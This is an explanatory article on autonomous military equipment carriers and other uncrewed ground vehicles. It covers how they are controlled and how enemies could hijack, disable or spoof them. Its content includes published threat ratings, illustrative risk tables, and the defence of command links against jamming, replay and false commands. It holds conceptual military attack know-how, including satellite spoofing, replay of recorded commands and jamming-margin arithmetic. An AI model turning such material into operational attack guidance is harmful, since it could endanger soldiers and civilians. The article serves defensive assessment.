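# Hijacking, disabling and spoofing of autonomous military ground vehicles, including by hand signals

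## Robotic equipment carriers and how they are controlled

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard, driven by a remote operator, its own software, or both. Armies use UGVs to lay and clear mines, scout, carry weapons and, most of all, move supplies and wounded soldiers. A UGV that carries a squad's loads and moves with the squad is called an equipment carrier, or robotic mule. It works within reach of the enemy and responds to radio messages, satellite signals, the look of the ground and, in some designs, a soldier's voice or raised arm. An enemy who can change one of these inputs may be able to change what the vehicle does.

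Hijacking means making the vehicle carry out an unauthorised person's commands. An enemy soldier who picks up a dropped controller and drives a loaded carrier to his own trench has hijacked it. Disabling means making the vehicle stop or become uncontrollable, as when an enemy blocks the operator's radio signal with interference (jamming) and the carrier halts in the open with the squad's ammunition. Spoofing means feeding the vehicle a false signal or appearance that it accepts as true. For instance, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites could make the vehicle miscalculate its position by 200 metres and steer for the wrong track. These examples are hypothetical. Hijacking and disabling are outcomes, while spoofing is a method, so a single attack can be both spoofing and disabling, as when a false position sends the carrier into a ditch.

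### Why armies want them, and what they have built

The first reason to use a robotic equipment carrier is the weight that soldiers carry. *Multi-Modal Interaction for Robotic Mules*, a 2014 paper by Taylor, Quist and colleagues for the US Army's vehicle research centre, put the average infantry soldier's load at more than 100 lb (45 kg), including weapons, ammunition, food, water and, increasingly, batteries for newer equipment. A carrier can take much of this load, and several designs can also recharge the batteries.

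Boston Dynamics built one of the best-known early equipment carriers, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), for DARPA, the US defence research agency. It walked on four legs, was about the size of a horse and carried 400 lb. It followed a human leader using stereo cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. US Marines took it on an exercise in Hawaii in 2014. They put it into storage late in 2015 because it was loud, hard to repair and awkward to fit into a patrol.

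Lockheed Martin's Squad Mission Support System (SMSS) had six wheels and carried 1,200 lb. Four of the vehicles went to Afghanistan for a trial in 2012. Soldiers with combat experience found the SMSS too noisy for patrol work, according to StrategyPage's *Mechanical Mule Makes Itself Sort Of Useful* (2012). Even without enemy deception, it could not distinguish soldiers from obstacles such as trees, so units used it mostly on roads.

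The Estonian company Milrem Robotics makes THeMIS, a tracked vehicle that carries about 1,200 kg and comes in supply, casualty evacuation and armed versions. Estonia has had it in service since 2019. Milrem delivered casualty evacuation and supply vehicles to Ukraine in September 2022, and Germany's defence ministry ordered 14 more for Ukraine that November.

The US Army's own programme, the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET), has two stages. The U.S. Army's *Robotic 'mules' set to modernize infantry brigade combat teams* reports that the Army chose General Dynamics Land Systems for Increment I, under a $162.4 million contract for 624 vehicles, with deliveries to begin in early 2021. Tricomo (2024), in *Army Announces Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport Inc. II Contract Awards*, describes this first model as a radio-controlled, eight-wheeled platform that carries 1,000 lb.

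Increment II is still in development. In September 2024 the Army gave American Rheinmetall Vehicles and HDT Expeditionary Systems a combined $22 million to build eight prototypes each. It wants twice the payload, less noise, an open architecture that makes upgrades easier, and a wireless mesh network (radios that relay one another's messages) for soldiers on foot. According to Tricomo, a production contract for up to 2,195 vehicles should follow late in fiscal year 2027 (summer 2027). From May to October 2025, an Army Reserve team asked units about the first model to refine the requirements for the second. The team received 80 responses from every component of the Army, according to Charles An (2026) in *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule*, which describes the study's method but not its findings.

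The Army has not publicly announced a production winner for S-MET. A photograph caption in Task & Purpose's *The Army wants an unmanned ground vehicle to evacuate wounded* states that the Army has "selected" HDT's Hunter WOLF, but that may refer only to the prototype award. The budget line that includes S-MET fell from $67.5 million in fiscal 2025 to a request of $0.5 million for 2026, according to figures reproduced in HigherGov's *Robotics and Applique Systems*. This does not necessarily mean S-MET was cut, because the line pays for several programmes, at least one of which moved elsewhere in the budget, and the Army's stated objective remained 2,819 vehicles, the sum of the two increments. Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* counts S-MET as progress in a field where the Army has cancelled larger projects.

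The S-MET that soldiers have today is a radio-controlled carrier, and a more complicated successor is at the prototype stage. The successor's mesh network and open architecture will be useful to soldiers, but will also give it more connections to protect.

### Control modes and what each one trusts

Here, a vehicle trusts an input if it acts on that input without an independent check. Each way of controlling a carrier relies on a different set of trusted inputs, and most carriers can be controlled in more than one way.

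**Remote driving.** The operator steers with a joystick, gamepad or handheld controller while watching the vehicle itself or its video. The radio, cable or satellite connection between operator and vehicle is the command link. In a 2013 demonstration, an operator controlled an SMSS by satellite from 200 miles away. Remote driving depends on each command coming from the vehicle's operator, and authentication checks that the sender is entitled to give it. The vehicle needs to interpret very little of its surroundings because the operator does so, but an operator driving by video depends on that video being accurate.

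Taylor and colleagues point out that the usual control unit, a ruggedised laptop or tablet, gives the operator more weight to carry and takes attention away from soldiering. Most of the other control modes exist to reduce that burden.

With **waypoint** control, the operator marks places on a map and the vehicle finds its own way between them. The SMSS could drive to a chosen point and could also retrace its route. Newer interfaces take even less work. In Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026), Bill Sheehy of BAE Systems said he had expected laborious plotting of waypoints but saw developers simply touch a screen. That vehicle is an armoured personnel carrier, and BAE says it has not reached full autonomy. A vehicle in this mode relies on the route it has received, its map, sensor data about what lies ahead, and its estimate of its own position, which often depends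 on satellite navigation. It can operate without constant radio contact, but the operator may then be late to notice a wrong turn.

In **follow mode**, the vehicle trails a chosen person or vehicle, and designs differ in how they identify that leader. General Dynamics Land Systems' *S-MET* offers a "following tether" for soldiers on foot, alongside a one-handed radio controller. According to StrategyPage, the SMSS followed whoever carried its controller. The LS3 tracked its leader with cameras and lidar. A tethered vehicle follows whoever holds the tether, and one that homes on a controller follows whoever has the controller, alive or dead, friend or enemy. If a vehicle follows by sight, its software has to determine whether the person in view is still the leader every time the leader passes behind a tree or among other soldiers.

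**Speech.** In woods at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in December 2012, a controller directed the LS3 with a vocabulary of ten spoken commands. "Follow tight" kept it on the leader's exact path, while "follow corridor" let it choose an easier route behind the leader. Taylor and colleagues later tested eight commands in a laboratory, with five speakers, 520 utterances and a recording of a large robot as background noise. The software recognised about 92% of the utterances correctly. "Stop", the most important command in an emergency, had the lowest rate, at 78.5%. In nearly all the errors, the software failed to recognise a command. It mistook one command for another only five times.

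In that prototype, the operator took control of the vehicle by saying "Robot". The paper does not describe any check on who was speaking. The operator had to press a button to talk into a phone they carried, so in practice control depended on having the phone. A microphone on the vehicle would pick up anyone close enough and loud enough. Voice control is moving towards ordinary language. American Rheinmetall has a two-year Army contract for four autonomous supply vehicles that soldiers will direct with natural-language voice commands, according to Truck News' *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles*.

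**Hand signals.** Soldiers already direct one another by arm signals, so they could control a carrier that recognized those signals without learning new commands or using a screen. The sensor can go on the vehicle or on the soldier. A camera on the vehicle gives the soldier nothing extra to carry and needs no radio, which helps a squad avoid being detected by its transmissions. But the soldier must be in the camera's view, other people may be in view too, and the vehicle treats whoever makes the signal as authorized. A wrist sensor registers only its wearer's movements and works in any light and from any side of the vehicle, but it needs a wireless link, and the vehicle will respond to whoever is wearing it.

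Taylor and colleagues chose a wrist-worn device over a camera because of darkness, obstructions and a camera's limited view. They did not discuss an enemy who signals to the vehicle, but the choice still has a large effect on security. A stranger would need to steal a device before he could give an order, whereas with a camera he would only need to stand where it could see him.

### One command, from the operator to the motors

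Taylor and colleagues built a prototype using an rGator, a robotic version of a John Deere utility vehicle, as a stand-in for a military carrier. With this prototype, we can trace a single order through the machine, such as an operator's signal to "stop".

1. **The operator.** A soldier with a smartphone strapped to the wrist makes the halt signal, and the phone's motion sensors record the movement. An attacker who has taken the phone can start the chain here with a perfectly genuine device.
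2. **The radio.** The phone sends the recorded motion to the vehicle over Wi-Fi. On any radio link an attacker may try to block the message, or to send one of his own that the receiver accepts.
3. **The onboard computer.** Software on the vehicle compares the movement with stored examples and selects the closest command. Whoever can alter this software or its stored examples can change what a signal means. Innocent error enters here too.
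4. **The planner.** This is the software that turns an instruction into a path and a speed. Taylor and colleagues do not describe one, and five simple gestures hardly need it. A vehicle that receives "go to the ridge" does need it, and the planner draws on the map, the estimated position and the obstacles that the sensors report. A false entry in any of them can turn a legitimate order into a bad route.
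5. **The drive controls.** Added hardware and software work the throttle, brakes and steering. An attacker who reaches the wiring or the messages at this level no longer has to imitate the operator at all.

Remote driving follows the same sequence but skips most of the interpretation, because a joystick movement translates almost directly into steering and speed. This leaves fewer places to attack and makes security depend more on the radio.

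The planner and the drive controls often come from different companies. For BAE's autonomous personnel carrier, Forterra supplies the driving software and RENK America the electronic controls. Sheehy told Defense Daily that the software had not allowed for the fact that a heavy tracked vehicle needs more power in a turn, whereas a wheeled vehicle slows down. A vehicle can move wrongly even when each component works as its maker intended, so strange movement alone does not prove an attack.

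### One observation, from the sensor to the motors

A vehicle in follow mode moves without new commands. On the rGator, stereo cameras tracked the user. In a system of this kind, a computer calculates distance from small differences between the images from two cameras set slightly apart. Tracking software then identifies which shape is the leader and where it has moved. A planner sets a speed and direction that keep the gap roughly constant, and the drive controls carry them out. This cycle repeats many times a minute.

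An attacker can change the scene by putting a person or an object where the cameras will see it. He can also interfere with the sensor, for example by dazzling it, or exploit the software that decides what the image contains. That software is probably where the SMSS made its error with soldiers and trees. An attacker can target satellite navigation at the same three points, with the satellite's radio signal in place of the scene. Designers often combine several sensors into one estimate, which is called sensor fusion, so an attacker may have to deceive more than one sensor at once.

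None of this passes through the command link, so a carrier in follow mode might still follow the wrong person even if the army authenticated every radio message perfectly. Excellent cameras, meanwhile, don't stop a thief who has a working controller. An assessment therefore has to cover both the command link and the vehicle's sensing, separately for each mode, because a soldier can switch modes in the middle of a patrol.

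### How armies use them now

Ground robots have become routine in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published in September 2026, reports that the Defence Ministry counted 25,143 missions in August. The ministry later revised that figure to 25,136. Monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October. The monthly figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026), a Ukrainian news report in Russian, add up to about 171,000 missions over those ten months.

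Ukraine uses unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) because small attack drones have made the ground near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to deliver supplies or collect the wounded, as the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a UGV company or battalion. The great majority of missions are supply runs, and a smaller number involve evacuation, mines, reconnaissance or direct attack.

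These totals show that the vehicles are useful, but they are a poor guide to how well the vehicles resist interference. According to the Kyiv Independent, units log each successful mission and earn points that they can spend on equipment. A carrier stopped halfway by jamming or dragged away by the enemy would not appear in a count of successes. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate the failure rate, let alone the share of failures that an enemy caused.

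The totals also don't separate missions by control mode. Operators still appear to drive most of these vehicles remotely, so even a very large number of missions provides little evidence about autonomous driving in combat. Soldiers usually don't walk beside the vehicle on a supply run to a forward position, so follow mode and hand signals are of little use there. Ukraine's experience is therefore most relevant to the command link, and much less relevant to carriers that move with a squad and visually track its leader.

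American plans point towards more autonomy. In August 2026 the Army picked six vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile, a project to produce autonomous prototypes for resupply and casualty evacuation near the front (Ashley John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). Both companies competing for S-MET Increment II are among the six, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*. Three months earlier, HDT Robotics (2026) had delivered Hunter WOLF vehicles to a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division for a week of operator training that was to include autonomy kits. The company calls the vehicle "battlefield tested" but does not say in its press release where it was tested, in which control mode, or against what kind of interference.

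## Deciding which attacks matter most

An army can't protect every weak point of an equipment carrier equally, so it has to rank them. Most ranking methods combine an estimate of how likely each attack is with an estimate of how much harm it would do. Both depend on what the enemy wants from the vehicle and how close he has to get to it.

### Aims and access

An enemy who captures a carrier gains its load and, perhaps more importantly, a working example of its software and sensors to study for weaknesses. Bates's *Driverless Vehicle Security*, a 2019 master's thesis on autonomous military supply vehicles, groups attacks by the attacker's aim. Besides capture, the aims she lists are to contaminate more vehicles with malicious software, confuse the troops on board, spy, and disable or destroy the vehicle. Confusing passengers hardly matters on an equipment carrier, which normally has none.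 The delay caused by a disabled vehicle matters a good deal. Bates suggests that an enemy may gain more from disabling a vehicle than from destroying it, because people must spend time repairing it, much as soldiers must help a wounded comrade.

An attack's risk rating depends on the attacker's aim as well as the technique. Bates considered an enemy who fakes a flat-tyre warning to make the vehicle slow down or stop. She rated this a medium risk if the enemy then captures the vehicle and a low risk if the enemy only wants to disable it, because capture also exposes secrets.

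Attacks also differ in the access they require. For some, the attacker only needs to see the vehicle and be seen by it. He can step into its path, wave at it or shine a light into its cameras with little or no equipment, but he has to come within reach of the soldiers guarding it. To jam or imitate a radio signal, he must be within radio range, which depends on the signal, the terrain and his transmitter. Bates cites researchers who could read a civilian car's tyre-pressure signals from 40 metres away. To reach the ports and wiring, he needs a parked or captured vehicle, or an accomplice in the workshop. If he compromises a supplier, he can get his software or component into the vehicle before the army takes delivery, without going near the front.

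Bates did not include attacks through suppliers in her ranking. She listed them as a subject for further research because so many companies make parts for a single vehicle.

An enemy who has the carrier in sight usually has a weapon too. Bates accepts that ordinary firepower is easier than deception if the enemy only wants to reduce the other side's strength. Deception is worth the trouble when the enemy wants the vehicle intact or wants to go unnoticed.

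### The Bates and Akram ratings

*Driverless Vehicle Security for Military Applications* (Bates and Akram, 2020) is a short article that condenses Bates's thesis. Bates and Akram consider a vehicle that drives itself through a desert war zone, carrying food, equipment and sometimes troops. They chose desert supply routes because these have few obstructions and are less hostile than other places an army might use such vehicles, so full autonomy may arrive there first. In the thesis, Bates assumed a highly skilled attacker with funding up to the level of a government.

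She adapted HEAVENS, a method for rating threats to the electronics of road vehicles. She scored each attack from 0 to 3 on five barriers: the expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity (access and time) and equipment it needs, and its cost. A low total means the attack is easy, so totals of 0 to 2 give the highest threat level, 4, and totals of 8 to 10 give level 1.

Bates measured impact by adding up scores for safety, money, politics, operations, and privacy and legislation. A low, medium or high effect scores 1, 10 or 100, except that safety scores 3, 30 or 300. The original method gives safety ten times the weight of operations or privacy. Bates cut this to three times because soldiers in a war zone already face lethal danger and a desert has few bystanders. A lookup table then combines the threat level and the impact level into one rating.

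The table below contains the three attacks that she rated high, with four others for comparison.

| Attack | Barrier total (threat level) | Impact total (impact level) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person walks in front of the vehicle to stop it | 2 (4) | 22 (2) | High |
| The enemy listens to troops through the vehicle's microphones | 2 (4) | 23 (2) | High |
| The enemy extracts the vehicle's movement history | 2 (4) | 23 (2) | High |
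| A false satellite position sends the vehicle into an obstacle, for capture | 4 (3) | 33 (2) | Medium |
| Jamming cuts off mission data | 1 (4) | 1 (1) | Medium |
| A captured vehicle returns to base with malicious software | 8 (1) | 610 (4) | Medium |
| A false satellite position leads the vehicle to an enemy camp | 8 (1) | 121 (3) | Low |

Walking in front of the vehicle takes no skill, money or equipment. The attacker only has to know that the vehicle will brake for a person, as a civilian driverless car would. The only obstacle is time, because a supply vehicle passes quickly. Nearly all the impact is political or comes from lost secrets, as troops lose faith in a vehicle that anyone can stop and the enemy gets the technology. Bates and Akram suggest changing the stopping rule in some zones, but acknowledge that this creates other problems.

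The microphones in the second attack belong to the vehicle's infotainment system, the part that plays music and displays information. Researchers had already broken into such systems in civilian cars over wireless connections. Bates and Akram would remove the system, since cargo has no use for it. An equipment carrier is unlikely to have an infotainment system, but one that takes spoken commands may still have a microphone, and soldiers talk beside it.

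A vehicle's movement history can lead the enemy to bases and other important sites. The proposed remedy is to wipe it after every mission and store random false locations alongside the real ones. Bates adds that the false locations must differ from vehicle to vehicle, or an enemy who captured two vehicles could compare their records and pick out the real locations.

Any of these remedies may increase a different risk. Removing wireless updates, for example, gives an attacker one less way to deliver malicious software, but it also prevents a vehicle far from its workshop from receiving an urgent repair. Bates and Akram also warn that ratings go out of date as technology spreads and attack equipment gets cheaper. This is a particular problem for armies because their vehicles last about 20 years.

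### Why the simple attacks came out on top

This is partly because the scoring gives an attack a high rating only if it is reasonably easy as well as harmful. Contaminating a whole fleet had by far the largest impact total, but the attacker must first capture a vehicle undamaged, then write software that nobody notices, then get the vehicle back to its base. These barriers brought its overall rating down to medium.

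In a separate study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar view of technical attacks. They examined how an enemy might use adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, to hide an object from military recognition software. They concluded that such attacks are hard to design and deploy, and that cheaper methods are often more effective. Their scenario was surveillance, not ground vehicles.

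However, one of their laboratory results counts against relying on secrecy. An attacker with complete knowledge of a simple image classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data had to build a substitute to practise on, and still cut the accuracy to 18%. Both attacks fed the altered images in digitally, which is much easier than fooling a camera outdoors. Even so, lack of inside knowledge may be a weaker barrier than Bates's scoring implies.

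Her ranking is also less certain than the labels make it look. All three high-rated attacks have a barrier total of exactly 2, the maximum for the top threat level. If the microphones were slightly harder to reach and scored one more point, the microphone attack would drop to medium.

Bates also made arithmetic errors. Her five impact scores for the attack that uses a false position to send the vehicle into an obstacle add up to 34, not the printed 33, which moves the attack up an impact level. With this correction, it would probably become her fourth high-rated attack and the first technical one, though she expected the vehicle's other sensors to detect the obstacle in most cases. Her barrier scores for watching through the vehicle's cameras add up to 6, not the printed 8, which would raise that attack from low to medium. Simple attacks still belong near the top, but these numbers don't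 justify neglecting satellite spoofing.

### What a desk study leaves out

Bates reasoned from published attacks on civilian cars and didn't test any attacks on a vehicle. Some of her assumptions fit a squad's carrier badly. The walking attack works only if military vehicles stop for people, as civilian ones must. The capture ratings also assume that the enemy succeeds in taking the vehicle away once it has stopped, though Bates says this isn't easy, especially with armed troops on board.

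*Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022), which covers civilian vehicles, warns that a rating may be inaccurate if the assessor ignores the attack path, the series of steps an attacker has to complete. To capture a carrier, for example, an attacker has to stop it, reach it and move it. If a squad is walking alongside, stopping it may be the easiest of these steps.

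Whether the vehicle is fully autonomous matters even more. Jamming has an impact total of only 1 in the table because Bates's vehicle needs no operator and would lose only information for its passengers. The same jamming could leave a remotely driven UGV stationary in view of enemy drones, and most of Ukraine's UGVs appear to be remotely driven. An assessor who used the desert rating for such a vehicle would badly underestimate the threat.

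### Assessing decisions as well as components

Bates worked from the enemy's aims to the sensor or system the enemy would attack. *Assessing autonomy vulnerabilities in military vehicles* (Lennon and Childers, 2017) starts with the vehicle's decisions and describes a general process for finding weaknesses in them. Its example is Autonomous Ground Resupply, a US Army programme meant to reduce the number of soldiers needed to deliver supplies. The Army was assessing the system for vulnerabilities before fielding it. According to *Autonomous Ground Resupply Autonomy Kit* (2018), the company Robotic Research built the hardware and software as a kit that could be fitted to different vehicles, and the first version focused on making vehicles follow a crewed leader.

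Lennon and Childers deliberately disclose no vulnerabilities in the resupply system, and their public abstract does not list the steps of the process. The paper is therefore evidence that the Army looked for such weaknesses, but not of how well the vehicles would resist an enemy.

The focus on decisions is still useful. A person who steps into the road can stop a vehicle for the enemy even if its cameras, software and brakes all work perfectly. An assessor who looked only for components that someone could break into might miss this attack. For a carrier in follow mode, the assessor could list the decisions that the software makes, such as whom to follow and when to stop, and ask what information each decision uses, who could change that information, and how a wrong decision would affect the squad.

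Judging how serious a wrong decision would be takes military knowledge as well as technical knowledge. A radio engineer can explain how the link might fail, but an infantry sergeant can better judge what happens if the ammunition arrives an hour late. The US military brings these people together in a discussion exercise called a cyber table top. DTE&A's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation*, from the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, describes the exercise as a bridge between technical and mission viewpoints. Participants can also identify components and interfaces whose suppliers deserve a closer check, an area that Bates left unrated. Under the current guide from the US Department of War (DoW, 2026), the exercise should identify possible vulnerabilities, demonstrated means of exploiting them, and the effect on the mission. Programme managers can then deal with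 the worst problems before formal cyber testing begins.

### The same carrier on a supply road and at the front

The ratings in this example are illustrative. They rest on reasoning alone, with no test or combat data behind the numbers.

Suppose a squad has a remotely driven carrier that brakes for people in its path and stops if it loses its command link. In the first setting, it works on a supply road 30 km behind the front and spends its nights in a lightly guarded yard. In the second, it moves with the squad at the front line, where enemy drones are often overhead. Each attack's score is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. *Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (Guzie, 2000), a US Army Research Laboratory method, also multiplies the chance of meeting a threat by the severity of its effect. Bates's threat level mainly measures how easy an attack is, while the likelihood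 here also accounts for whether an enemy is around to attempt it.

| Attack | Access needed | Supply road: likelihood × impact | Front line: likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the parked carrier | Physical contact | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Standing in its path | Sight of the vehicle | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Malicious software from a supplier | Compromised supplier | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
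| Jamming the command link | Radio range | 2 × 2 = 4 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

On the supply road, tampering ranks first because the carrier stands unattended for hours, and whatever an intruder installs could spread to other vehicles at the next service. Jamming ranks last, since few enemy jammers reach that far back and a soldier can drive out to recover a stopped carrier. At the front, jamming ranks first. The enemy has many more jammers within range, and a carrier that halts in the open may lose its load or give away the squad's position. Tampering is unlikely there and ranks last, because the squad is almost always with the vehicle.

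Standing in the carrier's path scores 8 in both settings, but for different reasons. Many people can walk onto a supply road, but they cause little more than a delay. Few enemies would step out in front of an armed squad, but stopping the carrier there could do serious harm. An escort might be enough on the road, while the squad at the front needs a quick way to get the carrier moving again. Assessors who report only the scores would hide these differences.

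Guzie made a similar complaint about the red, amber and green charts common in military assessments. They do not show how the assessor chose a colour, what would change it, or how confident he was. The supplier attack's likelihood of 1, for example, is little better than a guess. If the likelihood were 3, the attack would score 15 and rank first on the supply road and second at the front. The army can test in an afternoon whether its carrier stops for a person, but it cannot check every supplier that quickly.

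The control mode can also change the ranking of attacks. If the carrier follows its leader by camera, jamming the command link may no longer stop it. If the impact of jamming at the front is then rated 1 instead of 4, jamming's score falls from 20 to 5, and standing in the carrier's path becomes the highest-scoring attack there.

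## Protecting the command link

A command link carries the operator's commands to the vehicle and the vehicle's video and status reports back. Losing either can end a mission. Even if commands still reach the vehicle, an operator who can't see the ground ahead can't steer safely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that remote driving, still the usual way to control a UGV, needs a constant link.

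### Four attacks and the defences against them

An enemy can jam the link, listen in on it (interception), record a genuine command and transmit it again later (replay), or send false commands. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo et al., 2025), a survey of attacks on aerial drones, classes eavesdropping as passive and jamming as active. A passive listener transmits nothing, so the squad gets no warning that he is there.

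Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret key can read it. For authentication, the controller usually calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, then sends the code with the message. The vehicle repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A freshness check confirms that a message is new. For instance, the controller can number its commands, and the vehicle can reject any number it has already accepted.

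| Attack | Does encryption stop it? | Does authentication stop it? | Does a freshness check stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No | No | No |
| Interception | It hides the content, but not the transmission | No | No |
| Replay | No | Not on its own | Yes, if authentication protects the number |
| False commands | Not reliably | Yes, while the key stays secret | Not on its own |

In a replay attack, an enemy records a genuine command and sends it again later. Suppose an operator sends "forward" at 10:00, and the enemy replays it at 10:20, when the carrier is standing at the edge of a ditch. The enemy can't read the message, but he saw the vehicle move forward after the original transmission and can guess what it means. The authentication code is genuine because the operator's own controller produced it, so the vehicle can detect the replay only through the freshness check, which shows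 that the command is 20 minutes old.

Numbering alone can also fail if the enemy records a command while blocking it from reaching the vehicle. The vehicle has not received that number before, so it may accept the command when the enemy sends it later. A command therefore needs a time limit as well as a number.

*CITADEL* (2026), a study of software that detects jamming in industrial sensor networks, suggests that it is hard to catch a replay just by looking for unusual data. An attacker who controlled the gateway between two stages of the system and fed old recordings into the second escaped detection 93.7% of the time, while random alterations escaped at most 13.5% of the time. *CITADEL* proposes attaching a one-time value to every measurement and making both ends of the connection prove their identity. A carrier's operator needs this proof too, since false video could lead him to drive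 the vehicle into an obstacle.

None of these checks prevents jamming, because they work only on messages that arrive. Software can detect that regular messages have stopped and switch the vehicle to its lost-link behaviour, but it can't restore the link.

A link can also fail because messages arrive late, even if almost none are lost. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an attacker flooded a robot's network with connection requests. The share of lost data packets rose from 0.02–0.04% to only 0.08–0.4%, but the robot repeatedly came to a complete stop because its speed commands arrived late. An army that tests a link only for lost messages could therefore approve one that is too slow for driving.

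### What an encrypted link still gives away

Encryption doesn't hide that someone is transmitting. An enemy with direction-finding equipment may find the operator's position without decrypting the signal, and may then prefer to shell it rather than attack the link.

The size and timing of messages can also reveal information. *Can You Still See Me?* (2022) concerns reconstructing what a robot is doing from end-to-end encrypted traffic. *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (2023) deals with the same problem and evaluates defences partly by how much extra data and delay they add. A carrier could send dummy messages to make driving and waiting look alike to a listener, but these would take up capacity that the video may need and give a direction finder more transmissions to track.

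### Whether a signal gets through jamming

In a hypothetical example, an operator is 2 km from a carrier and an enemy jammer is 4 km from it. The jammer transmits 100 times as much power as the operator. Both antennas radiate equally in all directions, and nothing blocks either signal.

In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. The jammer is twice as far from the carrier as the operator is, which reduces its advantage from 100 times to 25 times. Engineers usually express such ratios in decibels (dB), a scale on which 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 20 dB is a factor of 100:

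signal ÷ jamming = (1 ÷ 100) × (4 ÷ 2)² = 1 ÷ 25, or about −14 dB

The operator's signal therefore arrives 14 dB below the jamming, and an ordinary radio would probably lose it.

A jam-resistant radio spreads its signal over a much wider band than the data need, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. The carrier's receiver uses the same pattern to gather the signal back together, while the jamming stays spread out. This advantage is called processing gain. A gain of 20 dB lifts a signal from 14 dB below the jamming to 6 dB above it, or about four times the jamming's power.

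That margin is narrow, equal to one doubling of distance. If the operator moved back to 4 km, or the jammer came forward to 2 km, the signal and the jamming would be equally strong. Many radios need the signal to be clearly stronger than the interference, so the link might fail before that point.

Processing gain also reduces the data rate. In a band of fixed width, 100 times the gain leaves room for only a hundredth of the data. That is enough for short steering commands but not for live video. Because the video is received at the operator's position, a jammer has to drown it out there, so the jammer's distance from the operator matters rather than its distance from the vehicle. An operator may still be able to command a vehicle after losing its video.

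Terrain can change the result, because a carrier's antenna is close to the ground, where hills, buildings and wet trees weaken a signal. Suppose a ridge between operator and carrier weakens the operator's signal by 20 dB, while a jammer on higher ground has a clear path. The signal falls from 6 dB above the jamming to 14 dB below it, which cancels the whole processing gain. If the ridge instead weakens the jamming by 20 dB and the operator has a clear path, the signal is 26 dB above the jamming.

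Even flat ground changes the calculation, because radio waves reflect off the surface and partly cancel the direct signal. At longer distances, power then falls roughly with the fourth power of distance rather than the square. The jammer's extra distance weakens the jamming by a factor of 16 instead of 4, and the operator's signal starts 8 dB below the jamming instead of 14 dB. An army can use the free-space calculation for a first estimate, but it has to measure the link on the kind of ground where the carrier will work.

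Antennas can also help protect the link. AFCEA's *Future Robots Will Be Easy on Soldiers, Tough on Foes* describes an earlier US Army project on radios for larger robotic combat vehicles. The radios' antennas could direct transmissions towards friendly troops and away from the enemy, and cancel some interference. The Army's researchers expected the radios to carry at least four video feeds over a kilometre or more. They kept their anti-jamming methods secret, and the article gives no results against a jammer.

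In a wargame reported by Charter97, the Russian side placed backpack jammers before the battle and substantially limited the American side's use of robotic vehicles. Operators struggled to stay in control, and the robots kept stopping and starting as they advanced, until enemy fire knocked them out. The outcome depended on what the game's designers assumed about the radios.

### Radio, relays, satellites and cable

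Changing the type of link can do more than improving the radio, but each type brings its own weakness.

| Link | Range | Exposure to the enemy | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Short, and shorter behind hills or buildings | He can jam it, intercept it and locate the transmitter | Breaks up under jamming or behind terrain |
| Relayed radio | Grows with each relay | He has more transmitters to find and can destroy a relay | Loses a relay, then finds another route or breaks |
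| Satellite | Almost unlimited within the service area | He can spot or locate the terminal and may jam it | Slows when many people use it, or stops for everyone at once |
| Fibre-optic cable | The length of the cable | He can't jam it, but can cut it or perhaps follow it | Snags or breaks, usually without warning |

Russian aerial drones have extended their control range by relaying the radio signal through another drone, a technique known as mesh, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear* (2026) describes. An airborne relay is especially useful to a ground vehicle because it can pass the signal over a ridge that would block a direct link to the operator. UGVs can also serve as relays, as Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine’s advanced UGVs execute missions* reports.

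The supply of modems limits the use of mesh networks. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine needs to build its own high-speed Mesh tech*, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister argues that the country needs to produce its own mesh modems. The US Army should test how well the next S-MET's mesh network works when it loses its best-placed relay.

Fibre-optic cable avoids jamming altogether. In the spring of 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence inventors, tested seven UGV models with fibre-optic control, according to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ: Ukraine’s clever fiber optic robots outwit Russian jammers* (2025). The full headline adds that the robots "keep tripping over rocks". These field trials show that the idea works on real vehicles, but not how long a cable lasts in combat. RAND notes that a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can sever the cable. A carrier that turns and doubles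 back among trees as it follows a squad would probably put more strain on its cable than one that drives straight out and back.

Satellite links solve the range problem. *Starlink* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, credits mobile satellite terminals with much of Ukraine's success with ground robots. Most of these terminals use Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

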